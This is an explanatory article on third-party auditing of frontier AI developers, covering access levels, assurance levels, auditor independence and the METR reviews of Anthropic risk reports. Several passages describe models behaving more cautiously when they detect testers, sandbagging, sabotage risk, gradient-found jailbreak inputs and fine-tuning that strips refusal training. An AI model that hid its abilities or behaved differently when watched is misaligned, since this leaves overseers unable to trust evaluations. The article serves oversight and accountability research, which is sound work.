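# Third-party auditing of frontier AI developers

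## What a third-party audit is and where the idea came from

In third-party auditing of frontier AI developers, outside bodies check whether the companies building the most capable AI systems are as safe and secure as they say. The idea comes from financial auditing, aviation and consumer product testing, where independent examiners inspect what the public cannot see and report on it. Researchers first applied it to narrow products such as face-analysis software, and later to large general-purpose models and the companies that develop them.

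Before a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic releases a model, its own staff test the model for dangerous abilities and write up the results, usually in a document called a system card. Readers have little means of checking a card's claim that the model passed. The card may leave out the exact test conditions, and nobody outside can tell whether the company softened or withheld a bad result. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes these gaps and notes that companies have legitimate reasons to keep some details private. A full account of how a model might help with a biological weapon could help somebody build one. Publishing more would therefore close only some of these gaps, so someone outside the company has to examine the private material on everyone else's behalf.

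### Terms

Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI as general-purpose models and systems whose performance on a broad set of capability tests is at most a year behind the best. The category therefore changes as the best systems improve. A self-driving car does not qualify, because it does only one thing. They chose capability over computing power or money spent because capability bears more directly on risk.

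Several frontier developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have each published a safety framework, which sets out how the company will assess severe risks from its models and what it will do when a model reaches a risk threshold. A framework might, for instance, require certain safeguards before the company releases a model that gives serious help with biological weapons.

Evaluation means measuring or analysing properties of an AI system or of the organisation that runs it. Verification means confirming whether a specific claim or commitment is true. For example, measuring how often a model gives usable help with a cyberattack is evaluation, while confirming that the developer ran that measurement on the version it later released is verification, which requires different evidence, such as test logs and dates. Assessment covers both.

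An audit is a systematic assessment against stated claims or standards that ends in a conclusion others can rely on. An assessment is first-party when a developer assesses itself and second-party when a customer assesses a supplier, as a bank might before buying access to a model. In a third-party audit, the auditor is neither the developer nor its customer.

People often use "audit" loosely for three other things. One is red-teaming, which *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) defines as a structured effort to find flaws, often by people who adopt an attacker's mindset. A red team produces a list of flaws and may well work for the developer. An auditor might use that list, but would also ask whether the red-teaming was done well and whether the developer fixed the flaws.

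A benchmark score is narrower still. *Auditing large language models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of TruthfulQA, which scores a model's truthfulness as a percentage on 817 questions across 38 subject areas. A high score does not show that the model will be truthful in a specialised field, and it gives no information about the company. The paper also distinguishes auditing from certification. Certification requires standards fixed in advance and institutions that protect the integrity of the process, whereas an audit can end with a list of failings and no certificate.

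### Outsiders who cannot see, insiders who are not independent

Gender Shades, a 2017 audit of face-analysis products, was an early test of whether outside audits change anything. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, which makes Face++. They used the products as any paying software developer could, and had each one classify the gender of people in a set of photographs balanced by gender and skin type. All three did worst on darker-skinned women. The researchers sent the companies the results in December 2017 with the company names removed, then published them with the names in February 2018.

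*Actionable Auditing* (Buolamwini and Raji, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies, Amazon and Kairos. By then, all three original companies had released new versions of their products, and their error rates on darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. The table gives the gap, in percentage points, between each product's highest and lowest error rates across groups.

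| Product | Named in the first audit | Gap, May 2017 | Gap, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | yes | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Face++ | yes | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| IBM | yes | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Kairos | no | not tested | 22.5 |
| Amazon | no | not tested | 31.4 |

This is decent evidence that naming companies in public pushes them to improve, though it wasn't a controlled experiment. Nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so both may have been improving too. Companies could also have used the published description to rebuild the photograph set and tune their products to it.

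IBM ran its own version of the test and reported an error rate of 3.46% on darker-skinned women, where the outside researchers found 16.97%. IBM had counted only the answers its software gave with at least 99% confidence. Neither figure was false, which is a good reason to have someone other than the vendor choose how errors are counted.

Audits of this kind have two built-in weaknesses: the auditors see only a product's outputs, and they usually arrive after the product has reached the public. Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, most of them at Google, went the other way and designed an audit for a company's own employees to run before launch. It has five stages, which they abbreviate to SMACTR:

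1. Scoping: the auditors establish what the product is for, which of the company's ethical principles apply and whom it might harm.
2. Mapping: they chart who built which part, interview the engineers and begin a list of ways the system could fail.
3. Artifact collection: they gather the documents on the data and the model, and note what is missing.
4. Testing: they try to make the system fail in the ways on the list, and rank each risk by likelihood and severity.
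5. Reflection: they compare the results with the principles, agree on repairs with the engineers and write a report.

The paper applies these stages to two invented products. The first, a smile detector for photo booths, works badly for some groups of people, but the company can go ahead after retraining it on more varied faces and asking users to opt in. The second is a tool that screens families for child abuse. A false alarm may separate a family and a missed case may leave a child dead, so the company may cancel the tool after the audit. It could not cancel the launch if outsiders audited the tool only afterward.

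Raji and colleagues concede that internal auditors share an interest with the organisation they are auditing. They present the internal audit as a complement to outside scrutiny, partly because it leaves documents that an outsider could later examine.

Three months later, *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* combined the two ideas. Its 59 authors, several of them at OpenAI, observed that more than 80 AI organisations had published ethical principles that outsiders could not check. They proposed that developers instead make verifiable claims, meaning falsifiable statements that evidence and argument can support or undermine. Third-party auditing is the first of ten mechanisms they recommend. The auditor would get privileged, secured access to private information, as an insider does, but would have its own reputation to protect, independent of the developer's product.

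Brundage and colleagues left most of the practical questions open. They sketched four possible arrangements: an independent body with government-backed power to impose sanctions, audits between government agencies, audits by private expert organisations, and internal audits whose results the company partly publishes (which involves no third party). They noted that there were no established techniques for auditing AI and that somebody would have to pay for the audits. They recommended only a task force to research how to conduct and fund them.

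*Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (2021) describes an auditor who sees the restricted information and then either vouches for the developer's claims or releases the information in anonymised or aggregated form. The paper also points out that using an auditor as an intermediary between competing companies avoids several of the antitrust problems that arise when competitors share information directly.

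### From products to frontier developers

Most earlier AI audits examined systems built for one purpose, such as recruitment or medical diagnosis. A large language model has many uses, and the company that trains it often does not know what others will build on it. Mökander and colleagues therefore divide the audit into three layers. A governance audit examines the company, a model audit examines the trained model before release, and an application audit examines a product built on the model.

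The risk that an AI system exposes private information shows why they want all three kinds of audit. A governance audit might find that nobody at the company was responsible for removing medical records from the training data, which questioning the model would not reliably reveal. A model audit can measure how far the model has memorised rare sequences from that data, which can happen even when the company's procedures are careful. An application audit might find that a recruitment assistant infers from an applicant's letters that she is pregnant. Examining the company's data handling or the model's memory would miss this, because the fact was never in the training data.

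Mökander and colleagues also argue that auditors of these models must ask open-ended questions about what could go wrong, as well as check compliance with rules, because standards hardly existed when they wrote. Their plan deliberately does not specify who the auditors should be.

Two papers later in 2023 applied the idea to frontier AI. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) proposes a regulatory regime whose initial safety standards include scrutiny by independent outside experts and rules that tie a model's release to its assessed risk. In 2020 auditing was chiefly a way for a developer to earn trust, but under this proposal a regulator could require it.

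*Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (Anderljung, Smith and colleagues, 2023) then set out six conditions for effective outside scrutiny, which form the acronym ASPIRE. The lead author was at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute. The paper introduces the conditions by warning that bad scrutiny can create a false sense of security, as it did at Enron, the energy company whose auditors failed to report its fraud.

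- Access: examiners need the model, its variants and information about how the company built it and how people use it, under controls that keep the model from leaking.
- Searching attitude: they must hunt for unknown dangers as well as run fixed tests, which developers can game much as Volkswagen gamed emissions tests.
- Proportionality to the risks: more capable, more novel and more widely used systems should get more scrutiny.
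- Independence: the developer gives up some control over who does the examining, what they examine, what access they get and what happens to the findings.
- Resources: examiners need money, computing power and time, including at least six months before release for the frontier models of 2023.
- Expertise: no single team knows enough, and some of the relevant knowledge, for example of biological weapons, may sit with only a few people in government.

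The condition on time has been the least well met. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues found that by January 2026 outside examiners rarely got more than a few weeks and often got only days.

The second condition raises the question of whether auditing is the right model. Anderljung and colleagues suggest that the examiners might be better understood as scientists than as auditors. An audit compares something with a standard, and there may be no standard for the frontier AI dangers that worry people most. An auditor who works only from a checklist will miss those dangers. But exploration alone, even if it finds a great deal, may not let the examiner tell a regulator whether the company did what it promised.

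### The 2026 definition and two hard cases

*Frontier AI Auditing* tries to cover both kinds of work. It defines frontier AI auditing as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and third-party evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards. Both must be based on "deep, secure access to non-public information". The definition includes evaluation because verification alone would reward vague claims, since a company that claimed only to have thought about safety before a release would easily pass.

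The definition covers the whole company because thieves can steal an unreleased model, and a model can do harm even when only employees use it. The authors want auditors to cover deliberate misuse, unintended system behaviour, information security, and harms that emerge from people's interactions with AI, such as emotional dependence. They also propose four AI Assurance Levels for how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves.

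All this describes a goal. The paper says that frontier AI auditing in its sense does not yet exist, but it also counts a review of an Anthropic risk report by METR, a non-profit evaluator, among the first audits at the lowest grade. These statements seem to conflict, but they probably mean that a few pieces of work had reached that grade while no regular practice had formed. The paper's authors include people at METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, which already test AI systems or other products, so they know the work at first hand and could also gain from more of it.

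The paper appeared in January 2026 together with the public launch of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a US non-profit. Miles Brundage, the paper's lead author, had worked on policy at OpenAI until October 2024 and co-founded AVERI in 2025. Kahn (2026) reported in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* that AVERI had raised $7.5 million toward a goal of $13 million, enough for 14 staff over two years.

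AVERI aims to make third-party auditing of frontier AI effective and universal, through research on standards, tools for auditors and policy work. It does not intend to become an audit firm, though Brundage mentions plans for pilot audits in *The Launch of AVERI*. Its funders include the philanthropic organisation Coefficient Giving, the AI Underwriting Company, which insures AI risks, and some current and former non-executive employees of frontier developers. No donor provides more than half of its funding. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab have also offered it free use of their models.

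Under the 2026 definition, a researcher who tests a model only through its public interface, with an ordinary account, is not conducting a frontier AI audit, because she sees no private information. She is still a third party doing evaluation. If she tests systematically against a stated claim and publishes a conclusion that others can use, she has carried out an audit in the broad sense, as the Gender Shades researchers did. Brundage and colleagues defend requiring access to private information by arguing that public products will reveal less and less, because developers may keep their most dangerous systems in-house and more capable models may deceive their testers or deliberately underperform.

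That seems right for most questions, but the outsider has the advantage of being treated like any other user. Suppose she wants to test whether a company notices when somebody splits a harmful task into innocent-looking pieces across several accounts. The test works only if the company gives her no special treatment, as the paper acknowledges. A good audit would need some of this ordinary, unannounced testing alongside its privileged access.

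The other hard case occurred in 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic assessed the safety of each other's systems. Each literally met the definition of a third party, since it was neither the developer nor, for this purpose, the customer of the system it tested. Few organisations could have brought more expertise. But a company stands to gain when its rival looks unsafe, and when the testing is mutual it also has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues require auditors to be free from commercial influence, and they list the exchange as a promising development without calling it an audit.

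Access would be a problem even if rivals audited each other fairly. An auditor of the whole company would need to see research plans and training details, which are what a company least wants a competitor to have. Competitors who exchange such information may also face antitrust problems, as Brundage and his co-authors warned in 2020.

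## What an auditor needs to see

Suppose a developer says its newest model cannot reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. One auditor spends three weeks asking the model for such help through the customer interface. Another also reads the company's test logs, trains a copy of the model further on hacking tools, and interviews the managers who approved the release. Both may report that the claim holds up, but the second auditor has ruled out many more ways the claim could be wrong.

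### Kinds of access

Most of the terms for an auditor's level of access come from software testing. With black-box access, an auditor can send the system inputs and study its outputs, much as a customer can. Gray-box access also lets the auditor see some of what happens inside the model, such as the probability it gave to each possible next word, or its activations, the numbers its artificial neurons produce while processing a text. White-box access lets the auditor see and run everything, including the weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model behaves. The auditor can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on new examples.

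*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) adds two categories of access. De facto white-box access lets an auditor run any analysis on the model without being able to copy the weights. Outside-the-box access covers what surrounds the model: source code, training data, documentation, deployment details and the company's own test results. Even an auditor with a full copy of the weights cannot use them to find out who approved the release or what that person knew.

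An auditor may not be able to answer that question from documents either. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko (2026) quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo thinks an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than one with none, and says auditors "need access to people, primarily."

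### The case against black-box audits

When Casper and colleagues wrote, every publicly known voluntary outside audit of a leading closed model had been black-box. They argue against this practice because nobody can try more than a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, so a black-box auditor has to guess which ones matter. Finding a harmful answer proves that the model can give one, but finding none proves little, because the trigger may be something no tester would think to type.

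An auditor with the weights can search more systematically. She can calculate a gradient, which shows how small changes to the input would push the model toward a forbidden answer, and use it to search for an input that produces one. These inputs often look like gibberish, so human testers would almost never find them. Researchers developed several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, both closed models, by using white-box methods on an open model and then trying the attack on the closed one. Casper and colleagues concede that some black-box methods, including prompts written by hand, do about as well against language models. But they argue that an auditor should have both because white-box methods find different failures.

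The paper also argues that looking inside a model can provide evidence that a problem is absent. Its example is sycophancy, here meaning that a model adapts its answers to a user's politics. A black-box auditor can only collect conversations in which this did not happen. A white-box auditor can train a classifier to detect, from the model's activations, whether the user has revealed that they are conservative or liberal. If the classifier cannot tell, the model is less likely to be adapting its answers to the user's politics. This is probably the weakest step in the argument, since the activations may contain the information in a form the classifier misses. The paper acknowledges that such methods are imperfect.

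The case for letting auditors fine-tune the model is stronger. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but this tends to suppress dangerous abilities without removing them. Researchers have almost entirely undone such safeguards by fine-tuning a model on a small number of harmful examples. An auditor who does the same learns what someone who stole the weights could make the model do, which questioning the model would not reliably reveal.

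Outside-the-box access, which includes access to a company's training records and internal test results, helps an auditor decide what to test. If the records show that an unrepresentative group of people rated the model's answers during training, she can test for the biases that group is likely to have passed on. If she has the company's own test results, she can focus on what the company did not test. She can also see how managers responded to bad results.

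Casper and colleagues conclude that white-box and outside-the-box access allow substantially more scrutiny, and that auditors should always disclose what access they had. Like Anderljung and colleagues, they warn that a poor audit can create false confidence. Their paper shows that better access makes better audits possible, but not how much it improves them in practice, because it surveys techniques and does not compare audits of the same system at different levels of access.

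*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum for any informative audit. Black-box testing gives concrete evidence about the system, works whatever the system's design, and carries less risk of leaks than deeper access. This is compatible with most of what Casper and colleagues say, since an auditor who only reads documents is also poorly equipped to judge a system. But the paper's claim that black-box results are guaranteed to match how a system would behave in practice no longer looks right.

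In August 2026 researchers at Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, gave frontier models the same tasks while changing who the user appeared to be. Krywko reports that the effects were small on average, but that the models tended to answer more cautiously and reason longer and more critically when the user seemed to work at an AI lab. Older models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they had recognised the user, but newer ones no longer do, which makes the change harder to spot. An auditor who tests under her own name may therefore see somewhat better behaviour than a criminal would.

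Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) cites this kind of problem as a reason to go beyond black-box evaluation, especially when testing for deception. White-box access should help, but nobody has shown that it solves the problem. Chiodo wants auditors to sample a model's behaviour in ordinary use, when nothing suggests that it is being tested. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that such samples do not reveal new problems before they happen.

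### Right about the model, wrong about the company

Even a perfect test of one model can mislead people about the company. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues call it an abstraction error when someone examines a part and draws a conclusion about the whole. They describe four kinds, any of which could undermine the cyberattack claim.

- Portfolio blindness: the auditor tests the flagship product, but the company also runs research models, versions for particular customers and internal tools with broader permissions. One of those may be much better at hacking.
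- Configuration drift: the model stays the same while the system around it changes. A month after the audit, the company lets the model run code or loosens a filter, and the old result no longer applies.
- Non-compositional safety: parts that are safe separately become unsafe together. The model refuses to plan an attack in a single chat, but helps with one when a program breaks the job into steps and feeds them to it.
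- Boundary mismatch: the public product is secure, but the servers that store the weights are not. A thief can run the stolen model without the filters that the auditor tested.

The last of these is plausible, since thieves have taken AI research secrets from at least two frontier companies. These errors are another reason Brundage and colleagues want auditors to cover the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions. A team with three weeks and access only through an API, the interface through which outside software uses a model, would struggle to do that. Brundage and colleagues intend their AI Assurance Levels to show readers how far a given audit went.

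### Four levels of assurance

Each level includes the access of the levels below it. The costs are rough estimates, and the last column gives the paper's January 2026 estimate of when each level might become possible.

| Level | Duration | What the auditor gets | Estimated cost | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | API access to several versions of the model, with safety filters on or off; some internal documents and interviews | $300,000–600,000 | Already possible |
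| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Gray-box access; samples of logs and training data; detailed safety documents; interviews across departments | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; authority to examine any system or decision | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs; hardware inspections; unannounced visits; several independent teams | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

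The two later dates depend on someone investing heavily and soon. AAL-1 is the recommended floor for all frontier AI, and AAL-2 is the recommended near-term goal for the most advanced developers. AAL-1 access is described as black-box, but it includes word probabilities, so Casper and colleagues would count it as gray-box.

To check the cyberattack claim at AAL-1, an auditor would run her own hacking tests on several versions of the model. She could report that in three weeks of API testing she found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. She would probably notice if the model wrote working exploit code on request, but she could miss an ability that only skilled prompting reveals. She would also have to trust the company about much of what she was shown, including its claim that no other relevant model existed.

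At AAL-2, the auditor would rerun a sample of the company's own cyber tests, remove all the model's safeguards and look for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance on a test). She would also check that the model she tested was the one in the public product. She could conclude that the company's results were genuine, that it had not reported only the favourable ones and that it had followed its release procedure. But she would still be assuming that her samples were typical and that nobody was trying to deceive her, so she could miss a secret model trained for hacking.

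An AAL-3 auditor would have the company's computing records, which should reveal any large training run that nobody had mentioned. She could also fine-tune each model to look for dormant hacking skills. Her conclusion could cover all the company's major models, and it would expire when something important changed. A company could still fool her by tampering with the monitoring equipment or colluding with others.

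AAL-4 is for readers who suspect that a developer is hiding something from its auditors. Several teams with no shared dependencies would verify the hardware and the logs, which should reveal even a small hidden training run meant to give a model hacking skills. Brundage and colleagues suggest using this level to verify an agreement between the United States and China, for example. They call AAL-4 infeasible today and AAL-3 very difficult at best.

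The four levels mostly grade how hard it would be for a company to mislead its auditor, whether carelessly or on purpose. They are less a measure of how good the tests are. If nobody yet knows how to bring out a model's full hacking ability, an AAL-4 auditor with flawless records could reach the same wrong answer as everyone else.

### What limited access has achieved

The best-known example of AAL-1 work is METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage risk assessment. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., October 2025) argued that there was a very low but not fully negligible risk of the company's deployed models acting on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a catastrophe. Anthropic gave METR redacted and unredacted drafts of the report, along with other materials, so METR could judge whether the public version left out anything important.

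In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed with the overall assessment of risk but disputed parts of the reasoning. The review is more useful to an outsider than Anthropic's report alone, because someone with no stake in the model's release read the full argument and found it broadly convincing. But METR was reviewing a case that Anthropic wrote, based largely on evidence that Anthropic chose.

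When METR (2026) reviewed the equivalent report on a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, it received five passages missing from the public version, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions. Asking questions improves on reading a finished document because the reviewer can follow up on weak points.

The forecast date for AAL-2 has passed, and no auditor appears to have published an audit under that label. The closest may be the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning, so that it could assess the risk from AI agents working inside the companies. This access addresses part of the portfolio problem, because the public cannot use those models. But the assessment window was only four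 weeks, and AAL-2 requires months.

Work of this depth is still unusual. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (September 2026) notes that in most third-party evaluations, evaluators have not had access to developers' live internal systems. There are exceptions, such as METR's red-teaming of the systems that OpenAI and Anthropic use to monitor their internal AI agents. No customer could do that, because the monitoring is not part of any product.

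It is less clear what companies do with the findings of outside evaluations. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026), by Stephen Casper, who also led the 2024 paper on black-box access, and three colleagues, covers 449 reports published by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 separate findings, of which the researchers classified 211 as possible safety hazards under developers' own safety frameworks, involving models or developers they could identify.

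They then looked for public evidence that anyone had acted on the findings. Of the 179 findings that met their criteria for significant risk, 154 (86%) had no specific and proportionate response from the company. A response counted only if the company described a particular measure, such as a new safeguard or a change to the model, and explicitly attributed it to the finding. Policymakers took up 40 of the 211 findings, but only one case led to binding action.

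The study would count a company that quietly fixed a problem as not having responded, so it does not show that developers ignored 86% of serious findings. Brundage and colleagues cite testing by British and American government institutes that uncovered problems which developers fixed before release, so evaluations with limited access do lead to some repairs. An outsider usually cannot find out which problems were fixed, and a deeper audit would not change that unless the auditor could go back and check.

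### Theft, leaks and trade secrets

Developers have good reasons to be careful about access. Anyone who obtains a model's weights can run it without the company's safeguards, and a rival who learns how the company trained it can save a lot of money. Export controls may bar foreign auditors from some material. Casper and colleagues also point out a less respectable reason, which is that an auditor may find poor performance or sloppy risk management that leads to embarrassment or a lawsuit.

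The industry is open to outside scrutiny. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), a body of frontier developers, supports secure third-party assessments "where appropriate", and OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes them as additional evidence for claims about capabilities and safeguards. The dispute is about how deep these assessments should go and who decides when they are appropriate.

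One reply is structured access, in which the model stays on the developer's servers and the auditor works through a controlled interface. The auditor might develop tests on a mock version of the model, with complete access to it, and then submit them to run on the real one. The interface is hard to design because some calculations could let someone reconstruct the weights without ever revealing one directly, even though sharing a small subset of the weights is probably harmless. Casper and colleagues therefore want a process for settling disputes when a developer objects to a request.

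Auditors could also work on the developer's premises with monitored equipment. The International Atomic Energy Agency similarly employs more than 300 inspectors who visit nuclear facilities. Companies negotiating a merger examine confidential data in isolated environments called clean rooms. They also use clean teams, whose members take no part in decisions where the information would create a conflict of interest. Contracts and professional penalties add some deterrence against leaks. Casper and colleagues argue that employees may pose a greater risk of leaks than auditors, because rival developers regularly try to hire them.

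Auditors also need to keep some material secret, because a developer that sees the test questions can train its next model to pass them. This is one reason why *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) calls for protection on both sides. A secure enclave, a sealed area of a computer chip, can run an auditor's test on a developer's model without either party seeing the other's material. OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software, has tried this with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, though only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

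These methods protect weights better than they protect ideas. An auditor who learns a valuable training method will still know it if she later works for a competitor. Developers will therefore probably keep controlling what auditors publish, even when they give them extensive access. For example, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

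### Researchers without an invitation

All these arrangements depend on the developer granting access. Many other people test models with ordinary accounts, and a developer's terms of service may forbid the probing that a safety test requires. A researcher who tries to get a model to explain how to make a weapon looks much like a person who wants to make one. She may lose her account or fear a lawsuit.

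In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed that developers make two commitments. Under a legal safe harbor, developers would promise not to sue people for good-faith safety research that follows agreed disclosure rules. Under a technical safe harbor, they would also protect those researchers' accounts from suspension. The technical safe harbor is harder to run because someone misusing a model could pose as a researcher. Someone therefore has to decide who qualifies, and if the developer decides, it can favour researchers with whom it has good relations.

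Protection of this kind does not ensure that anyone reads what the researcher finds. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem by borrowing from the way software companies handle security bugs. It calls for standard flaw reports, developer disclosure programmes that cover more than security, and a way to pass reports on to every company affected. Sharing reports matters because a method that works on one model often works on others, as the attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 showed.

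*FLARE-AI* (2026), which also concerns flaw reporting, criticizes policy debates for concentrating on in-house testers and contractors. It classes evaluators under contract to a developer as second parties and keeps "third party" for independent ones. There are more uninvited researchers, and they can react quickly when a new problem appears. They cannot replace auditors who can inspect logs and question staff. However, a public, dated flaw report would give a developer something specific to answer, and would make a failure to respond easier to notice than it was for most of the findings in the Belfer study.

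## What makes an auditor independent

A stranger who reports a flaw owes the developer nothing. An auditor who reads the company's logs and interviews its staff is there because the company agreed to it, and she may want to come back. How far readers should trust her conclusion depends on what else the company controls. Five questions cover most of it:

- Who pays the auditor?
- Who chooses the auditor?
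- Who sets the scope of the audit?
- Who controls what the auditor publishes?
- Who checks the auditor's work?

### How capture happens

Capture occurs when an auditor comes to serve the interests of the company it audits. It can happen without a bribe or a lie. Suppose a developer can hire any of several firms to check that its new model cannot reliably assist with cyberattacks. The company wants a favourable report, and every firm wants next year's contract. One firm gets an ambiguous test result and interprets it in the company's favour. Another insists on testing an internal tool that the company would rather leave out. The company will probably rehire the first firm. Readers cannot reward the stricter firm, because the evidence is confidential and the two reports may look much alike. Over the years, strict firms lose business or become less strict.

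Fear of losing its reputation should discourage an auditor from favoring a client, but only if people are likely to find out that the auditor was wrong. An auditor who vouches for a company that then causes a disaster may never work again. Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, collapsed in 2002 after the fraud came out. Andersen had the same reputation to protect before then, but it also earned about $52 million from Enron in 2000, more than half of it for work other than auditing.

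Needing access to a company can compromise an auditor's independence, just as a fee can. A researcher whose career depends on seeing inside frontier companies has a reason to stay on good terms with them even if they don't pay her.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence on capture comes from factory audits. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with the environmental regulator of Gujarat, a state in western India. Since 1996 the state had required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Under the state's safeguards, the regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no audit firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and an auditor that filed false reports could lose its certificate.

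Even so, plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the sample, would cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

The researchers took all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions and moved a random half of them to a new system:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
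2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
3. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, auditors whose readings came closer to the repeat readings earned more.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention than very low readings. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as compliant, and the pollution they reported was 50% to 70% higher. The plants then cut their actual pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest plants made most of the reduction.

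Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully when the plant could neither choose nor pay them. That is strong evidence that letting plants choose and pay their auditors corrupted the audits, and that replacing a few dishonest auditors would not have fixed the problem.

It is harder to tell which of the changes worked, because the researchers introduced them together. They argue that the changes depend on each other. Without repeat readings, a plant could secretly pay the auditor it was assigned. Auditors could also still win work by being known as lenient if they weren't randomly assigned. Gujarat's old system already certified and rotated its auditors, which is a reason to doubt that these measures will be enough for AI auditors.

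Duflo and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to other sectors. A second inspector can repeat a pollution reading, but no instrument can show whether a company's argument for a model's safety is sound. Repeat checks could still cover the measurable parts of an AI audit, such as a sample of test results. Gujarat also had 42 audit firms and hundreds of plants in the experiment's first year. Frontier AI has a handful of developers and not many more organisations able to examine them, so assigning auditors by lottery would not change much.

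The plants also faced a regulator that could close them or cut off their electricity. It kept its harshest penalties for the worst polluters, which probably explains why those plants improved most. An honest AI audit may not change what the company does if nobody can impose a penalty.

### The charge of audit-washing

*Outsider Oversight* (2022), by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and three co-authors, compares audit systems in finance, environmental regulation and health. It concludes that audits alone are unlikely to make the makers of AI systems accountable, and that the design of the surrounding institutions needs sustained attention. For *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), Sasha Costanza-Chock, Raji and Joy Buolamwini catalogued 438 people and 189 organisations whose work involved or related to algorithmic audits, surveyed 152 of them and interviewed ten industry leaders. They found that without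 widely used standards, outsiders could hardly verify a claim that a product had been audited. They recommended mandatory independent audits against clear standards, disclosure of the main findings, and some way of evaluating the auditors.

A company is audit-washing when it uses a weak or narrow audit to look safer than the audit shows. In 2021, critics accused HireVue, which sells software for assessing job applicants, of doing this. HireVue had publicised a favourable outside audit of one particular use of its software, and the critics objected that its announcement implied a broader audit.

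Audit-washing can happen even when the auditor is scrupulous. She can write an accurate report on the one thing she was allowed to examine, and the company can then advertise it as if it covered everything. A frontier developer could do this with a good review of a single risk report. Auditors can partly protect themselves by stating in the first lines of their reports what they did not examine.

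### METR and Apollo Research

METR, the non-profit that reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report, has a strong claim to financial independence. It has not accepted funding from AI companies, and it cannot take donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. Its listed funders include the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and the UK government's AI Security Institute. A small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office.

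METR refuses money from frontier companies but accepts free tokens, the units in which developers meter the use of their models, and calls the amount significant. It uses the tokens for its own research and engineering as well as for evaluations. A developer that fell out with METR could therefore withdraw tokens as well as access. Elizabeth Barnes, METR's founder, has explained that METR competes with the frontier companies for staff. Refusing their money makes it harder to hire.

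*Clarifying METR's auditing role* explains that METR's early work on GPT-4 and Claude should not be considered an audit. METR did that work under non-disclosure agreements, had no right to share its findings outside the companies, and lacked the access needed for a proper evaluation.

By 2026 METR could publish, though the terms varied. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could veto their review or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers made minor changes after its comments without altering their conclusions. This is reassuring about that review, but even an unused veto can affect what reviewers write. If Anthropic had blocked the review, the public might never have known it existed.

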